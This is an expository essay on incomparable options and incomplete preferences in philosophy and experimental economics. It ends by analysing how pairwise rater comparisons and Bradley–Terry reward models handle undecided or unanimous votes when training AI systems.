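Chang's main objection to the vagueness view is that we can resolve borderline cases by tossing a coin, but not hard comparisons. Suppose Jack has to put a balding man in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". If the man is a borderline case, Jack can toss a coin, and if Jill puts him in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if they have to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they can really disagree, and tossing a coin can't settle who is right.

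People also argue over borderline cases of "poor" or "cruel", which suggests that the difference comes from value words in general. Chang replies that theories of vagueness let people settle borderline cases arbitrarily, so anyone who takes this view needs a new theory. Her test also uses the coin to decide what to say about Mozart, whereas the student would use one to decide what to do. The student could accept the result without believing it had revealed the better career.

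### A range of weights

Economists describe a person with incomplete preferences by giving her several utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every option. She prefers *x* to *y* only if all of them agree:

*x* is preferred to *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) for every *u* in the set

In 1962, Robert Aumann studied utility without the completeness assumption that a person can rank any two options. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, recounts Aumann's example of a person who prefers cocoa to a lottery that will probably give her coffee, but prefers the lottery to cocoa if it will probably give her tea. There may be no exact probability at which she switches, just a range in which she has no preference. Aumann showed that a single utility function can respect all her preferences, but it will also rank options that she doesn't. In 2004,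 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, under standard conditions, a set of utility functions can represent such preferences exactly.

The student's choice shows how this works. Suppose that the legal career pays $70,000 and scores 4 out of 10 for interest, while the artistic career pays $40,000 and scores 7. If each $10,000 of pay counts as one point and *w* is the weight on pay, then

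*score* = *w* × pay + (1 − *w*) × interest

The student considers any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable. Law scores 5.2 and art 5.8 at a weight of 0.4, while law scores 5.8 and art 5.2 at 0.6. Because the ranking depends on which weight she uses, she has no preference. The table shows what happens as the legal salary changes.

| Legal salary | Law's lead at weight 0.4 | Law's lead at weight 0.5 | Law's lead at weight 0.6 | Result |
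|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | −1.20 | −0.75 | −0.30 | Art is better |
| $70,000 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | No ranking |
| $71,000 | −0.56 | 0.05 | 0.66 | No ranking |
| $90,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 | Law is better |

The $71,000 job beats the $70,000 job at every weight, but neither beats art at every weight, so the example satisfies all three premises. A student with a single weight of 0.5 would be indifferent at $70,000 and choose law at $71,000.

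A raise settles the choice in favor of law only if law scores higher even at the weight least favorable to it. At that weight, 0.4, law is 0.6 points behind and each extra $10,000 adds 0.4 points, so the raise must be more than $15,000. At 0.6, the weight most favorable to law, law leads by 0.6 points and each $10,000 cut lowers its score by 0.6 points, so a cut of more than $10,000 makes art better. The careers therefore cannot be ranked when the legal salary is between $60,000 and $85,000. A wider range of weights would widen this salary range.

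In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley applied the same rule to beliefs. Suppose a $10 ticket pays $18 if a new product succeeds, and an investor thinks the chance of success is between 40 and 60 percent. The ticket is worth $7.20 on average at the lower figure and $10.80 at the higher one, so she has no preference between buying it and keeping her money. Bewley assumed that people in this position keep what they already have.

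Several theories can explain the student's preferences as the model describes them. On the epistemic view, one weight is correct and she doesn't know which. For Broome, each weight could be an acceptable way to make "better" precise. At each weight, one career scores higher or the two are equal, so it can be true that one is better or they are equal, even though there is no truth about which. Rabinowicz has proposed that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either, and each weight could then stand for a permissible preference. Data that fit the model therefore can't show which theory is right. The zone also begins at exactly $60,000 and ends at exactly $85,000, and Broome finds such sharp boundaries hard to believe.

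Chance makes these preferences harder to apply. Suppose one ticket gives the student law plus $1,000 if a coin lands heads, and art plus $1,000 if it lands tails. A second ticket gives her art alone for heads and law alone for tails. The first ticket has a higher average score at every weight, yet whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two tickets give her. In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare argued that she should choose the first ticket, or "take the sugar", but there is still little agreement.

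### Whether incomplete preferences cost money

A common defense of completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose the student has the $70,000 legal job. Someone offers to swap it for the artistic job, and because she has no preference between them, she may agree. The same person then offers her a legal job at $69,000 in exchange for the artistic one. Again she has no preference and may agree. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with the job she started with, at $1,000 less. Someone who was indifferent between the first two jobs would refuse the second swap, because she would prefer the artistic job to the $69,000 one.

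Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing money pump, because nothing obliges the student to accept the second swap. If she refuses it, the trader has exchanged one job for another and made no profit. But if she accepts both, she ends up with something worse than she could have kept. Gustafsson argues that a sequence of choices can't be irrational unless some choice, preference or belief in it is irrational.

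He also constructs a pump that does force the student's choices, by adding the principle that she should avoid any situation in which she could later make herself worse off but not better off. Critics reply that she can safely enter such a situation if she then makes the harmless choice.

The student can also protect herself by remembering what she has turned down. If she follows the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I gave up", she can swap the $70,000 legal job for the artistic one, but she will then refuse the $69,000 job. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems would have complete preferences, points out that money-pump arguments aren't mathematical proofs and that they assume, probably falsely, that the agent won't follow a rule of this kind.

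The rule means that two people with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently because of their pasts. Some critics add that once the student refuses the $69,000 job, she acts as though she had a complete ranking. But that ranking would depend on which job she gave up first, so it is little evidence of what she valued beforehand. Her past can also matter for ordinary reasons, since someone who keeps switching between law and art will not succeed at either. Broome sees nothing irrational in a person changing her mind and ending up worse off, as long as she disowns the earlier choice. The puzzling case is a person who endorses both swaps at the same time.

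Chang once suggested that this dependence on earlier choices gave parity a special role, because people choosing between equally good options can ignore their past choices. Boot answers that people choosing between incomparable options must also remember their past choices, so repeated choices can't easily distinguish parity from incomparability.

The other tests also give similar results for several theories. A large enough raise can settle the choice on all of these theories, including Raz's. He accepted that a large amount of one good may be better than another good even when a smaller amount is incomparable with it. The table shows what each theory predicts if people choose in ways that are reasonable under that theory. The last column also assumes that people stop thinking when they no longer expect to find an answer, because the philosophers made no claims about response time.

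| Theory | Small improvement | Large improvement | Coin toss | Repeated choice | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality, for comparison | Settles the choice | Settles the choice | Acceptable | Either option, with no risk of loss | Short once she sees the tie |
| Incomparability | Usually changes nothing | Can settle the choice | Acceptable, since reason favors neither | Either option, if she avoids what is worse than she gave up | Long at first, shorter once she accepts that there is no ranking |
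| Parity | Usually changes nothing | Usually settles the choice | Acceptable, but she may prefer to commit herself | The same option, once she has committed herself | Long while she decides what to commit to |
| Rough equality | Usually changes nothing | Settles the choice | Acceptable | Either option, if she avoids what is worse than she gave up | Long at first, shorter once she sees that the comparison can't be more precise |
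| Vagueness | Brings "better" closer to being true, without settling the choice | Settles the choice | Acceptable, as in other borderline cases | Varies as she draws the line in different places | Longest in the middle of the vague zone |
| Ignorance | Tips the choice if her estimates were almost equal | Settles the choice | Sensible only if finding out costs too much | Becomes stable as she learns more | Long until she learns more |

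## Experiments that let people say neither option is better

The small-improvement argument relies on judgments that philosophers expect a thoughtful person to make about careers, drinks or artists. In *Hard Cases of Comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2017) ran what they describe as the first test of whether people make these judgments. Economists have also paid people to choose among gambles or gift cards while letting them answer "I don't know", pick several options at once or leave the choice to chance. Most experiments on preference reversals did not offer such responses. Offering them lets researchers count how often people decline to rank two options, although a person may decline because she is unsure, likes both equally or sees no ranking.

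### Law, art and two extra holidays

Messerli and Reuter asked 99 people online whether a successful career as a lawyer was better than a successful career as an artist, worse, or neither better nor worse. Another 97 people compared careers at two law firms. The researchers then added two holidays to one of the careers and asked again. Finally, they asked whether a law career with the extra holidays was better than the same career without them.

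| | Law or art | Two law firms |
|---|---|---|
| Said at first that neither was better | 42 of 99 | 92 of 97 |
| Of these, said the same after the holidays were added | 33 (78.6%) | 9 (9.8%) |
| Of these, called the improved law career better than the plain one | 20 | 1 |

Nearly everyone who saw no difference between the law firms chose the one with extra holidays, as people do when two options are equally good. Most of those undecided between law and art stayed undecided, and 20 people accepted all three premises of the small-improvement argument. But more than half of the participants preferred one career from the start, so those 20 were only a fifth of everyone who compared law with art.

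Thirteen of the 33 who stayed undecided said that law with two extra holidays was no better than law without them. They may have thought two holidays too trivial to count. If so, their answers don't show whether they considered law and art equally good, because the holidays wouldn't have broken a tie.

In a second experiment, people chose between going out with friends once a week and doing sports once a week. Of the 41 people who were undecided, 60 percent stayed undecided when the evening with friends came with a one-dollar bonus. Of those, 71 percent agreed that friends plus a dollar was better than friends alone. People know what both activities are like, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their indecision. Messerli and Reuter also think it implausible that most people would fail twice in a row to notice which option they prefer. That argument is weaker, because an extra dollar won't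 settle the choice for someone who can't tell whether she values the evening with friends $10 more or $10 less than the sports.

Messerli and Reuter call the full pattern a violation of transitivity, but only the relation "not better than" fails to carry over from one pair to the next. This is not a mistake if some options cannot be ranked against each other.

### How many holidays would settle it

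Messerli and Reuter also tried to find out whether undecided people see the options as strictly incomparable or as "roughly comparable", their term for both parity and rough equality. They asked 155 people to compare careers in law and architecture, and 71 said neither was better. These 71 then said how many extra holidays, from 0 to 21, would make them choose one of the two careers (about nine on average), and rated how important holidays were to them.

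Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if two careers are strictly incomparable, a person who finally picks one must be picking it for the holidays. People who value holidays more should therefore need fewer of them, so the importance of holidays should correlate negatively with the number required. If the careers are roughly comparable, the number should depend mostly on how rough the comparison is. The correlation was −0.07, far from statistically significant, and they took this as support for rough comparability.

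Finding no correlation in a sample this small is weak evidence that none exists. With 71 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.17, so a moderate negative correlation is still possible. A single rating of importance is also a crude measure, because two people who care equally about something may rate it differently, one as "very important" and the other as "somewhat important".

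A more serious problem is that rough comparability also predicts a negative correlation. Suppose that a student uses a range of weights for pay against interest, and that law scores 0.6 points below architecture at the weight least favorable to law. She needs more than 12 holidays to choose law if she values each at 0.05 points, but more than six if she values each at 0.1 points. Both theories therefore imply that people who value holidays more should need fewer of them, and the absence of this pattern suggests that the measurements were noisy. The question also gave participants no way to say that no number of holidays would be enough.

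### Drinks, degrees and coin tosses

Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, tested whether the pattern depends on how much is at stake. They asked 151 people to name a pair of drinks, events or courses of study where they could not tell which was better, and then offered a 5 percent discount on one of them. Another 146 people went through the same steps and said whether tossing a coin would be an appropriate way to choose.

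| Choice | Still undecided after the discount | Of these, preferred the discounted option to the same option at full price | Accepted a coin toss, among those still undecided | Accepted a coin toss, among those the discount decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 38% | 6 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 21 of 33 |
| Two events | 37% | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 18 of 24 |
| Two courses | 51% | 17 of 29 | 15 of 29 | 14 of 25 |

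When choosing between drinks or between events, most people who had just said they couldn't tell which option was better chose the one offered at a small discount. People who say this often seem to mean that the options are about equally good.

Most of those who stayed undecided showed the full pattern only when the choice was between courses of study, and Reuter and Messerli concluded that it is typical only of important choices. But a 5 percent discount is worth a few cents on a drink and could be worth more than a thousand dollars on a degree, a difference the researchers acknowledge. In another experiment they tried to vary importance alone, by asking people to choose between two countries to live in for either one year or 25 years, with a bonus of a dollar a week. The full pattern appeared in 13 of 39 undecided people for the short stay and 22 of 42 for the long one, a difference that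 could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The total bonus still grew with the stay, from $52 to $1,300.

The order of the questions seems to matter more. When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people only whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price, 85 to 91 percent said yes. Yet most of the people who had already answered "neither better nor worse" about two drinks or two events gave that answer again. They may have already decided that the discount was too small to matter, stopped paying attention, or wanted to seem consistent. A researcher who asks all three questions in a row will therefore find fewer people who accept the whole argument than one who spreads them out.

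The coin-toss results conflict with what some philosophers expected. Chang considers a coin toss the wrong way to settle a hard choice, and the philosopher Peter Schaber claimed that people find it inappropriate. In these experiments, people accepted a coin toss about as readily when they were still undecided as when the discount had settled the matter, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The importance of the choice had a clearer effect, with 75 percent accepting a coin toss for a year abroad and 50 percent for 25 years. One participant objected, "Can't leave a major decision to random chance." Reuter and Messerli accept that what people find appropriate doesn't establish what they ought to do.

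### Paying people who say "I don't know"

All of these choices were imaginary. When choices involve real money, a researcher has to decide what to pay someone who answers "I don't know". If the researcher picks an option at random, people who enjoy leaving things to chance will say "I don't know" even when they have a preference.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) told participants that a computer program would learn from their answers which gambles they liked, and would then choose for them between two gambles they had not seen. The program would ignore any question answered "I don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to report their real preferences and to leave out answers that might lead the program to a worse choice.

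The gambles' payouts depended on whether an online dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one paid $11 if the word was a verb and $9 if it wasn't, and another paid $2 or $14. Participants could prefer either gamble, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. More than 1,300 people took part in the study, including 639 in the main sample.

In the main sample, 39 percent of participants declined to rank at least one pair, and they declined an average of 3.3 pairs out of 50. These responses made up about 3 percent of all comparisons in the sample. People rarely confused declining to rank a pair with calling it a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. The gambles in pairs they declined to rank also differed more in their payoffs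 than those in pairs they called equal.

When other participants knew the exact chance of each outcome, 37 percent still declined at least once, so uncertainty about the dictionary was not the main reason for declining. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their own taste for risk. The participants' explanations fit this conclusion, but they also make it doubtful that many found the gambles incomparable. Of those who had declined, 75 percent said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and only 17 percent said they didn't know how to compare them. Someone with a weak preference she can't identify would give the first answer.

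Nielsen and Rigotti gave a separate group of 200 people more complex options, hiding some of the payoffs and writing others as long sums that included unknown amounts. The share who declined at least once rose to 76 percent. When both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb and a different unknown amount if it was, 36 percent said they didn't know. About half said so for the long sums. These results are a useful check that people say they don't know when they should, but most of them could probably have ranked the gambles once they saw the amounts. The 76 percent therefore includes many people who declined because they didn't know the payoffs.

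Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the payment method doesn't strictly reward honest answers. They also point out that a person who would rather toss a coin than take either gamble has no way to teach the program this. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that someone could try to manipulate the program, but found little sign of it. Participants also chose between the same gambles for ordinary payment, and where they had stated a preference to the program, their choice matched it 86 percent of the time.

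### Forced choices and hidden indecision

The same participants also compared every pair without the option to call it a tie or say they didn't know. In this forced version, 4.0 percent of their choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 percent of the strict preferences they stated when they had all four answers. The second figure rises to 3.3 percent if violations that involve ties are included. Forcing people to choose adds inconsistency, but much of the original gap comes from leaving those violations out.

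Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for incomplete preferences that people had not reported. Sometimes a participant said she preferred one gamble when she was free to decline to rank the pair, but chose the other when she had to pick one. Nielsen and Rigotti called this "indirectly revealed" incompleteness. These reversals occurred in 14 percent of the cases where people had stated a preference, and 95 percent of participants had at least one. In all, 98 percent of the sample counted as having incomplete preferences, because they had either reversed a preference in this way or openly declined to rank a pair.

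The 98 percent figure is not a believable estimate of incomparability, because a participant who states about 45 preferences and has a 5 percent chance of carelessly changing each one has a 90 percent chance of at least one reversal. Some participants were clearly careless. When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, participants failed to prefer it in 11 percent of cases.

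Nielsen and Rigotti's best evidence for their interpretation is that people reversed their choices most often on the pairs that others declined to rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles. Those pairs were evidently hard, but if people could rank the two gambles and found them close in value, some would also waver and others would say they didn't know. The researchers accept that their data can't rule out random variation in people's choices.

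### Telling a tie from indecision

Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, inferred from people's choices whether they were indifferent or undecided, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti relied on people to say which they were. In a laboratory at the University of St Andrews, participants saw 50 menus of two to four options. Each option was a pair of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés or restaurants, and people could choose as many options from a menu as they liked. About half had to choose at least one, while the others could also say "I'm not choosing now."

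At the end, the computer picked one menu for each person, who received a pair of cards from it. People who stuck to their earlier choice also received £2.40, those who had put off choosing received £2.10, and those who changed their minds received £1.20. Anyone who had chosen everything on the menu got a random option, so choosing everything was risky for people who didn't like all the options equally.

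A participant who chooses both coffee cards and bookshop cards when a menu offers only those two may like them equally or be unable to rank them. The next menu adds supermarket cards, which she prefers to coffee cards. If she likes coffee cards and bookshop cards equally, she must also prefer supermarket cards to bookshop cards, so she will choose only the supermarket cards. If she can't rank coffee cards against bookshop cards, she may drop only the coffee cards. In general, people keep or drop equally liked options together, but they may keep one and drop the other when they can't rank them. This is another form of the small-improvement test, and it doesn't require participants to describe their own state of mind.

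People who can't rank the options may also choose nothing. Gerasimou therefore compared each person's 50 decisions with three models. In the first, the person ranks all the options. In the other two, the ranking is incomplete, and the person either chooses every option that no other option beats or puts off choosing unless one option is at least as good as all the others. A model counted as a good fit if no more than five of the person's decisions departed from it.

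Gerasimou reports that 33 percent of the 273 people analyzed best fit a model with a complete ranking, and 22 percent best fit one of the models with an incomplete ranking. None of the models fit the rest. Of the 37 people who best fit the model in which people put off choices, 30 seemed to like some options equally and to be undecided about others, as the theory allows.

Incomplete preferences best fit the choices of 44 of the 135 people who could postpone choosing, but only 16 of the 138 who couldn't. Those who could postpone were also more consistent. Thirteen percent of them never contradicted themselves when they did choose, compared with 4 percent of those who always had to choose.

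Individuals' classifications were less stable. Of the people who were free to wait and fit some model, only 20 percent fit the same model in the first half of the experiment, in the second half and overall. Seventeen people moved from an incomplete ranking to a complete one, and eight moved the other way. Some may have worked out their preferences during the experiment. If so, they had been undecided at first even though the options were comparable.

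Other researchers disagree about whether incomplete preferences are needed to explain such choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues let people put off choosing between headphones. For most of those who did, an incomplete ranking fit their choices better than a complete one. But Bouacida, who let people choose more than one option, found that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more behavior than the standard model, and that indifference was widespread.

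### Leaving the choice to chance

Someone who can't rank two options might prefer to let chance decide. As Halevy and colleagues recount, the economists Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl used this idea in an experiment published in 2019. Participants could bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn without knowing the mix of colors. They compared this bet with a series of lotteries with known chances of winning. Each time, they could choose the bet, choose the lottery or let chance decide between them.

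Indifference can explain leaving it to chance at only one point in the series. If the bet is exactly as good as a 45 percent chance of winning, a 50 percent chance must be better. A person who leaves it to chance at several points in a row must either like the mixture more than both of its parts or have no ranking of them. To separate the two explanations, Cettolin and Riedl asked how much people would pay for the mixture. They treated a price of zero as a sign of incomplete preferences, because someone who likes the mixture more should pay something for it. In Nielsen and Rigotti's summary of the result, incomplete preferences explain some of the randomizing and a taste for randomizing explains the rest. The test is imperfect because a person who likes the mixture only slightly more might also decline to pay.

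A rival explanation is that people's choices involve some randomness, so a person who slightly prefers one gamble will still sometimes choose the other. In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported that about 70 percent of people varied their answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Feldman and Rehbeck found in 2022 that people's use of mixtures was related to how much their choices varied when no mixture was available. Someone who would choose one gamble 60 percent of the time might therefore accept a mixture even though they prefer that gamble.

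Halevy and colleagues tried to measure how much of the randomizing each explanation accounts for. In each round, 218 University of Toronto students saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger, with a chance to win $30, or split their chances between the two bets. A student who distrusts her judgment has a good reason to split her chances even if she can rank all the options, because an even split wins half the time whichever shape is larger.

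The students also compared each bet with lotteries whose chances they knew. Some of their choices, taken together, were inconsistent with any complete ranking. For example, a student who prefers betting on the left shape to a 60 percent chance of winning shouldn't split her chances evenly, since that gives her only a 50 percent chance. Students split their chances in 63 percent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 percent of these cases and hedging another 38 percent. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 percent, which fit neither explanation, to incomplete preferences. They regard 30 percent as a minimum, because a student without a complete ranking can still happen to choose as if she had one.

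One pair of squares and one pair of rectangles had almost the same areas, and students identified the larger shape about equally often in both (58 and 55 percent). Yet half of them treated the choice between the squares as exactly even odds, compared with 18 percent for the rectangles. Judging a rectangle means combining two lengths, so having more features to weigh seems to leave people undecided where they would otherwise see a tie. But the students were undecided about a fact, namely which shape was larger, and they all wanted the same $30, so the result doesn't show that anyone is unable to rank two values.

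### How the format changes the answer

Nielsen and Rigotti also review earlier experiments that used other formats. In the 1980s, Cohen and colleagues let people answer "I do not know", but the experimenter then chose for them. In 2015, Cubitt and colleagues let people mark answers they were unsure of, but still made them give an answer. Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomize at any point in a list of prices.

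| Experiment | How people could show indecision | Share of people who did so |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | About 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Put off the choice for a small fee | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Say "I don't know", which the program ignores | 39% |
| Gerasimou | Put off the choice for a small fee | 51% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Leave the choice to chance | 50–75% |
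| Cubitt and colleagues | Mark an answer as unsure | 87% |

The options also differed between experiments, so the format can't account for all of the variation, but indecision was rarest where admitting it meant giving up control of the choice and most common where people lost nothing by admitting it. People may also answer "not sure" for many reasons other than finding the options incomparable. The stricter measures, which require a particular pattern of choices, gave lower figures of 20 percent of people in the law and art experiment and 22 percent in the gift card experiment. Even these figures probably include some people who were only unsure.

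The share of choices left undecided was much smaller than the share of people who were ever undecided. Participants declined to rank about 3 percent of the pairs of gambles and put off about 7 percent of the gift card choices. But these were small decisions about money or shopping, and a third of the people who compared careers in law and art were still undecided after the extra holidays. Nobody has run a paid experiment on careers, so the difference could come from the stakes, the kinds of value involved or the fact that no money depended on the answer to the career question.

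The experiments also give little evidence of a distinct type of person who can't rank things. Nielsen and Rigotti examined personal characteristics including age, education and income, and only gender predicted who would decline. Women were more likely to decline than men. In the experiment with shapes, 73 percent of students made choices in at least one round that no complete ranking could explain, even allowing for hedging, but only 19 percent did so in five or more of the 12 rounds.

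## What a pairwise training comparison records when a rater cannot decide

A rater who compares AI responses for training data usually has to pick one, even if she can't rank them, and the developer records only the pick. How much information this loses depends on how the developer uses the picks.

### One score for each response

Developers usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score *r*, and the chance that a rater chooses *x* over *y* depends only on the gap between their scores:

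P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

| Gap between the scores | Predicted share choosing the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change how likely the votes are, because that depends only on the differences between scores.

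Giving each response a single score assumes that preferences are complete, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It also assumes that preferences are transitive. Koriyama and Liang (2026) point out in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that such scores cannot represent a cycle in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model also determines the strength of the third preference from the other two. If 73 percent choose A over B and 73 percent choose B over C, each pair's scores differ by 1, so the scores of A and C differ by 2, which implies that 88 percent choose A over C.

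When votes split 50–50, the model gives both responses the same score. That is correct if raters find them equally good, but votes also split evenly when raters can't rank the responses and guess, or when half the group firmly prefers one response and half the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify the mixture of preferences in a group of raters from pairwise votes alone, and that they need rankings of at least three responses.

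### How a spelling correction can settle a hard choice

Pairwise training comparisons can reproduce the small-improvement test. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what a brain scan means for her chances. Response *x* gives the survival figures bluntly, while response *y* is comforting and leaves them out. The raters can't rank honesty against comfort here, so they guess, and their votes split 50–50. Response *x+* is *x* with its spelling mistakes corrected. Raters choose *x+* over *x* 95 percent of the time, but they still split 50–50 between *x+* and *y*.

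No scores fit all three results. The even splits require *x*, *y* and *x+* to have equal scores, but the 95 percent vote requires *x+* to score 2.94 higher than *x*. If the developer has the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best fit is about *r*(*x*) = 0, *r*(*y*) = 0.66 and *r*(*x+*) = 1.33.

| Comparison | How raters voted | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| *x+* over *x* | 95% | 79% |
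| *x+* over *y* | 50% | 66% |
| *y* over *x* | 50% | 66% |

The model's predictions are off by 16 percentage points on every pair. It predicts that two-thirds of raters prefer *x+* to *y* and two-thirds prefer *y* to *x*, although no rater expressed either preference. It also understates the raters' one clear preference, for *x+* over *x*.

The spelling correction has, in effect, settled the choice between honesty and comfort. If someone had corrected *y* instead, the comforting response would have ranked higher. If someone had corrected both, and raters had compared all four versions equally often, neither style would have an advantage. Even then, the model would predict that nearly 73 percent of raters prefer the corrected version of one style to the uncorrected version of the other, when they actually split evenly.

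The scores also depend on which pairs the developer collects. With ten times as many comparisons between *x+* and *x*, the predicted preference for *x+* over *y* rises from 66 to 78 percent, even though the votes between *x+* and *y* have not changed.

Collecting more votes of every kind doesn't solve the problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when no scores fit the votes, Bradley–Terry training converges to the scores whose predictions come closest, and the remaining error is permanent. In their simulations, as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted percentages fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points when the preferences fit the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not.

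Pukdee and his co-authors also say that single scores are sure to fit data in which the winning and losing responses were drawn independently of each other. They warn that the model may be wrong when someone makes one response by editing the other, as *x+* was made from *x*.

Training can turn a small false preference into a large difference in behavior. Developers adjust an AI system to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from its original behavior. In the ideal solution, the system's new chance of giving a response is proportional to

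original chance × e^(score / τ)

where τ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the system originally gave *x+* and *y* equally often. If τ is 1, it will now give *x+* about twice as often as *y*. If τ is 0.1, it will give *x+* more than 700 times as often, and patients will almost never see the comforting reply.

### When every vote goes the same way

The opposite problem arises when raters never hesitate. Suppose they compare road plans that an AI system has recommended and, like the city official who puts lives before money, always choose the plan with fewer deaths. No finite gap between the plans' scores predicts a vote of exactly 100 percent, so a larger gap always fits the votes better, and the fitted gap grows without limit.

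Azar, Rowland and colleagues showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023) that when every vote favors the same response, the penalty for departing from the system's original behavior stops working, whatever its weight, and the trained system never gives the losing response. Raters may want that result if their votes reflect a sacred value. But a small sample can also produce a unanimous vote by chance. If 80 percent of people prefer a response, there is a 51 percent chance that three randomly chosen raters will all vote for it.

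Azar and colleagues observe that reward models avoid infinite scores in practice because developers use regularization, a general term for methods that limit how extreme a model's answers become. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model with a form of regularization that slows the growth of the score gap as a preference approaches certainty. Azar and colleagues instead propose replacing the unlimited gap with the share of comparisons a response would win, which can't exceed 100 percent.

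These methods sensibly prevent a developer from reading too much into three votes, but when the value really is absolute, they put a price on it. Suppose that regularization holds the gap for one death at 5, and that the model, based on raters' choices between equally safe plans, adds 0.1 to a plan's score for every $10 million it saves. A plan that causes one more death will then get the higher score if it saves more than $500 million, even though the raters would have rejected it however much it saved. If the developer had allowed a gap of 10, the price of a life would have been $1 billion, so the figure reflects a technical setting, not the raters' views. The model could avoid this only if its score for savings leveled off before reaching the gap allowed for one death.

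A vote also doesn't show how much the choice matters to the rater. She may barely prefer the response she picks, or she may think that nothing could justify the other one. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference only from how many raters agree. Suppose that 60 percent of raters think an AI system must never write satire about a prophet, while the other 40 percent mildly prefer the satire to a refusal. The refusal then scores 0.41 higher than the satire. The spelling correction hardly matters to anyone, but because 95 percent of raters voted for it, it adds 2.94. A model that adds these effects will score a correctly spelled satire well above a misspelled refusal.

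### Letting raters say more

The simplest remedy is to let raters call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does this for direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts the AI system to fit the votes without training a separate reward model. A tie option separates undecided raters from raters who firmly disagree with each other, since the second group has no reason to use it. But the method treats tied responses as about equally good and moves their scores closer together. In the brain scan example, raters would call both *x* and *x+* tied with *y* while still preferring *x+* to *x*. One standard tie model, which Roger Davidson published in 1970, in effect counts a tie as half a win for each side, so the score of *y* would again be halfway between the scores of *x* and *x+*.

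Raters could instead have separate buttons for "equally good" and "incomparable". Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) built a model for these two answers and the two ordinary preferences in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. They note that developers commonly discard pairs on which the rater won't choose, and argue that a refusal to choose is useful because it shows where two goals conflict.

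The model gives each response a separate score for each goal, such as honesty and comfort. It then gives each of the four possible answers a strength. The probability that a rater picks an answer is e^strength for that answer divided by the sum of e^strength over all four. With two goals, the strength of "incomparable" grows with the difference between the first response's lead on one goal and its lead on the other.

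Suppose the frank response leads by 4 points on honesty and trails by 4 on comfort, and the spelling correction adds half a point to each. With plausible settings for the rest of the model, the probabilities are as follows.

| Answer | Strength of the answer | *x* against *y* | *x+* against *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | Half the sum of its leads | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| Second is better | The same number with the sign reversed | 4.6% | 2.8% |
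| Equally good | Fixed at 1 | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Incomparable | 0.35 × the difference between its leads | 78.2% | 77.3% |

The correction hardly changes the answers, as expected under the small-improvement argument when two options have no ranking. Neither the Bradley–Terry model nor the tie model can reproduce this pattern.

The extra button has costs:

- The developer has to know in advance how many goals the raters are weighing.
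- Training becomes less reliable. Drago and colleagues proved that no model that meets their basic requirements for two or more goals avoids the problem of false solutions, where training stops at an answer that is only the best among its neighbors. The resulting error can include a part that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data.
- With two goals, the answers reveal the scores on each goal except for which goal is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of scores fit the same answers equally well.

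In all of these cases, a developer can still recover the total score, with every goal weighted equally. Using that total restores a complete ranking, but the developer, not the raters, will have chosen the equal weights.

Drago and colleagues also assume that people answer "incomparable" because their goals conflict, and they set aside people who are confused or lack information. But experiments that let people decline to choose suggest that many who decline are simply unsure. The model would record their uncertainty as a conflict of values. The work is mainly mathematical, with a small simulated example, so it doesn't show how real raters would use an "incomparable" button.

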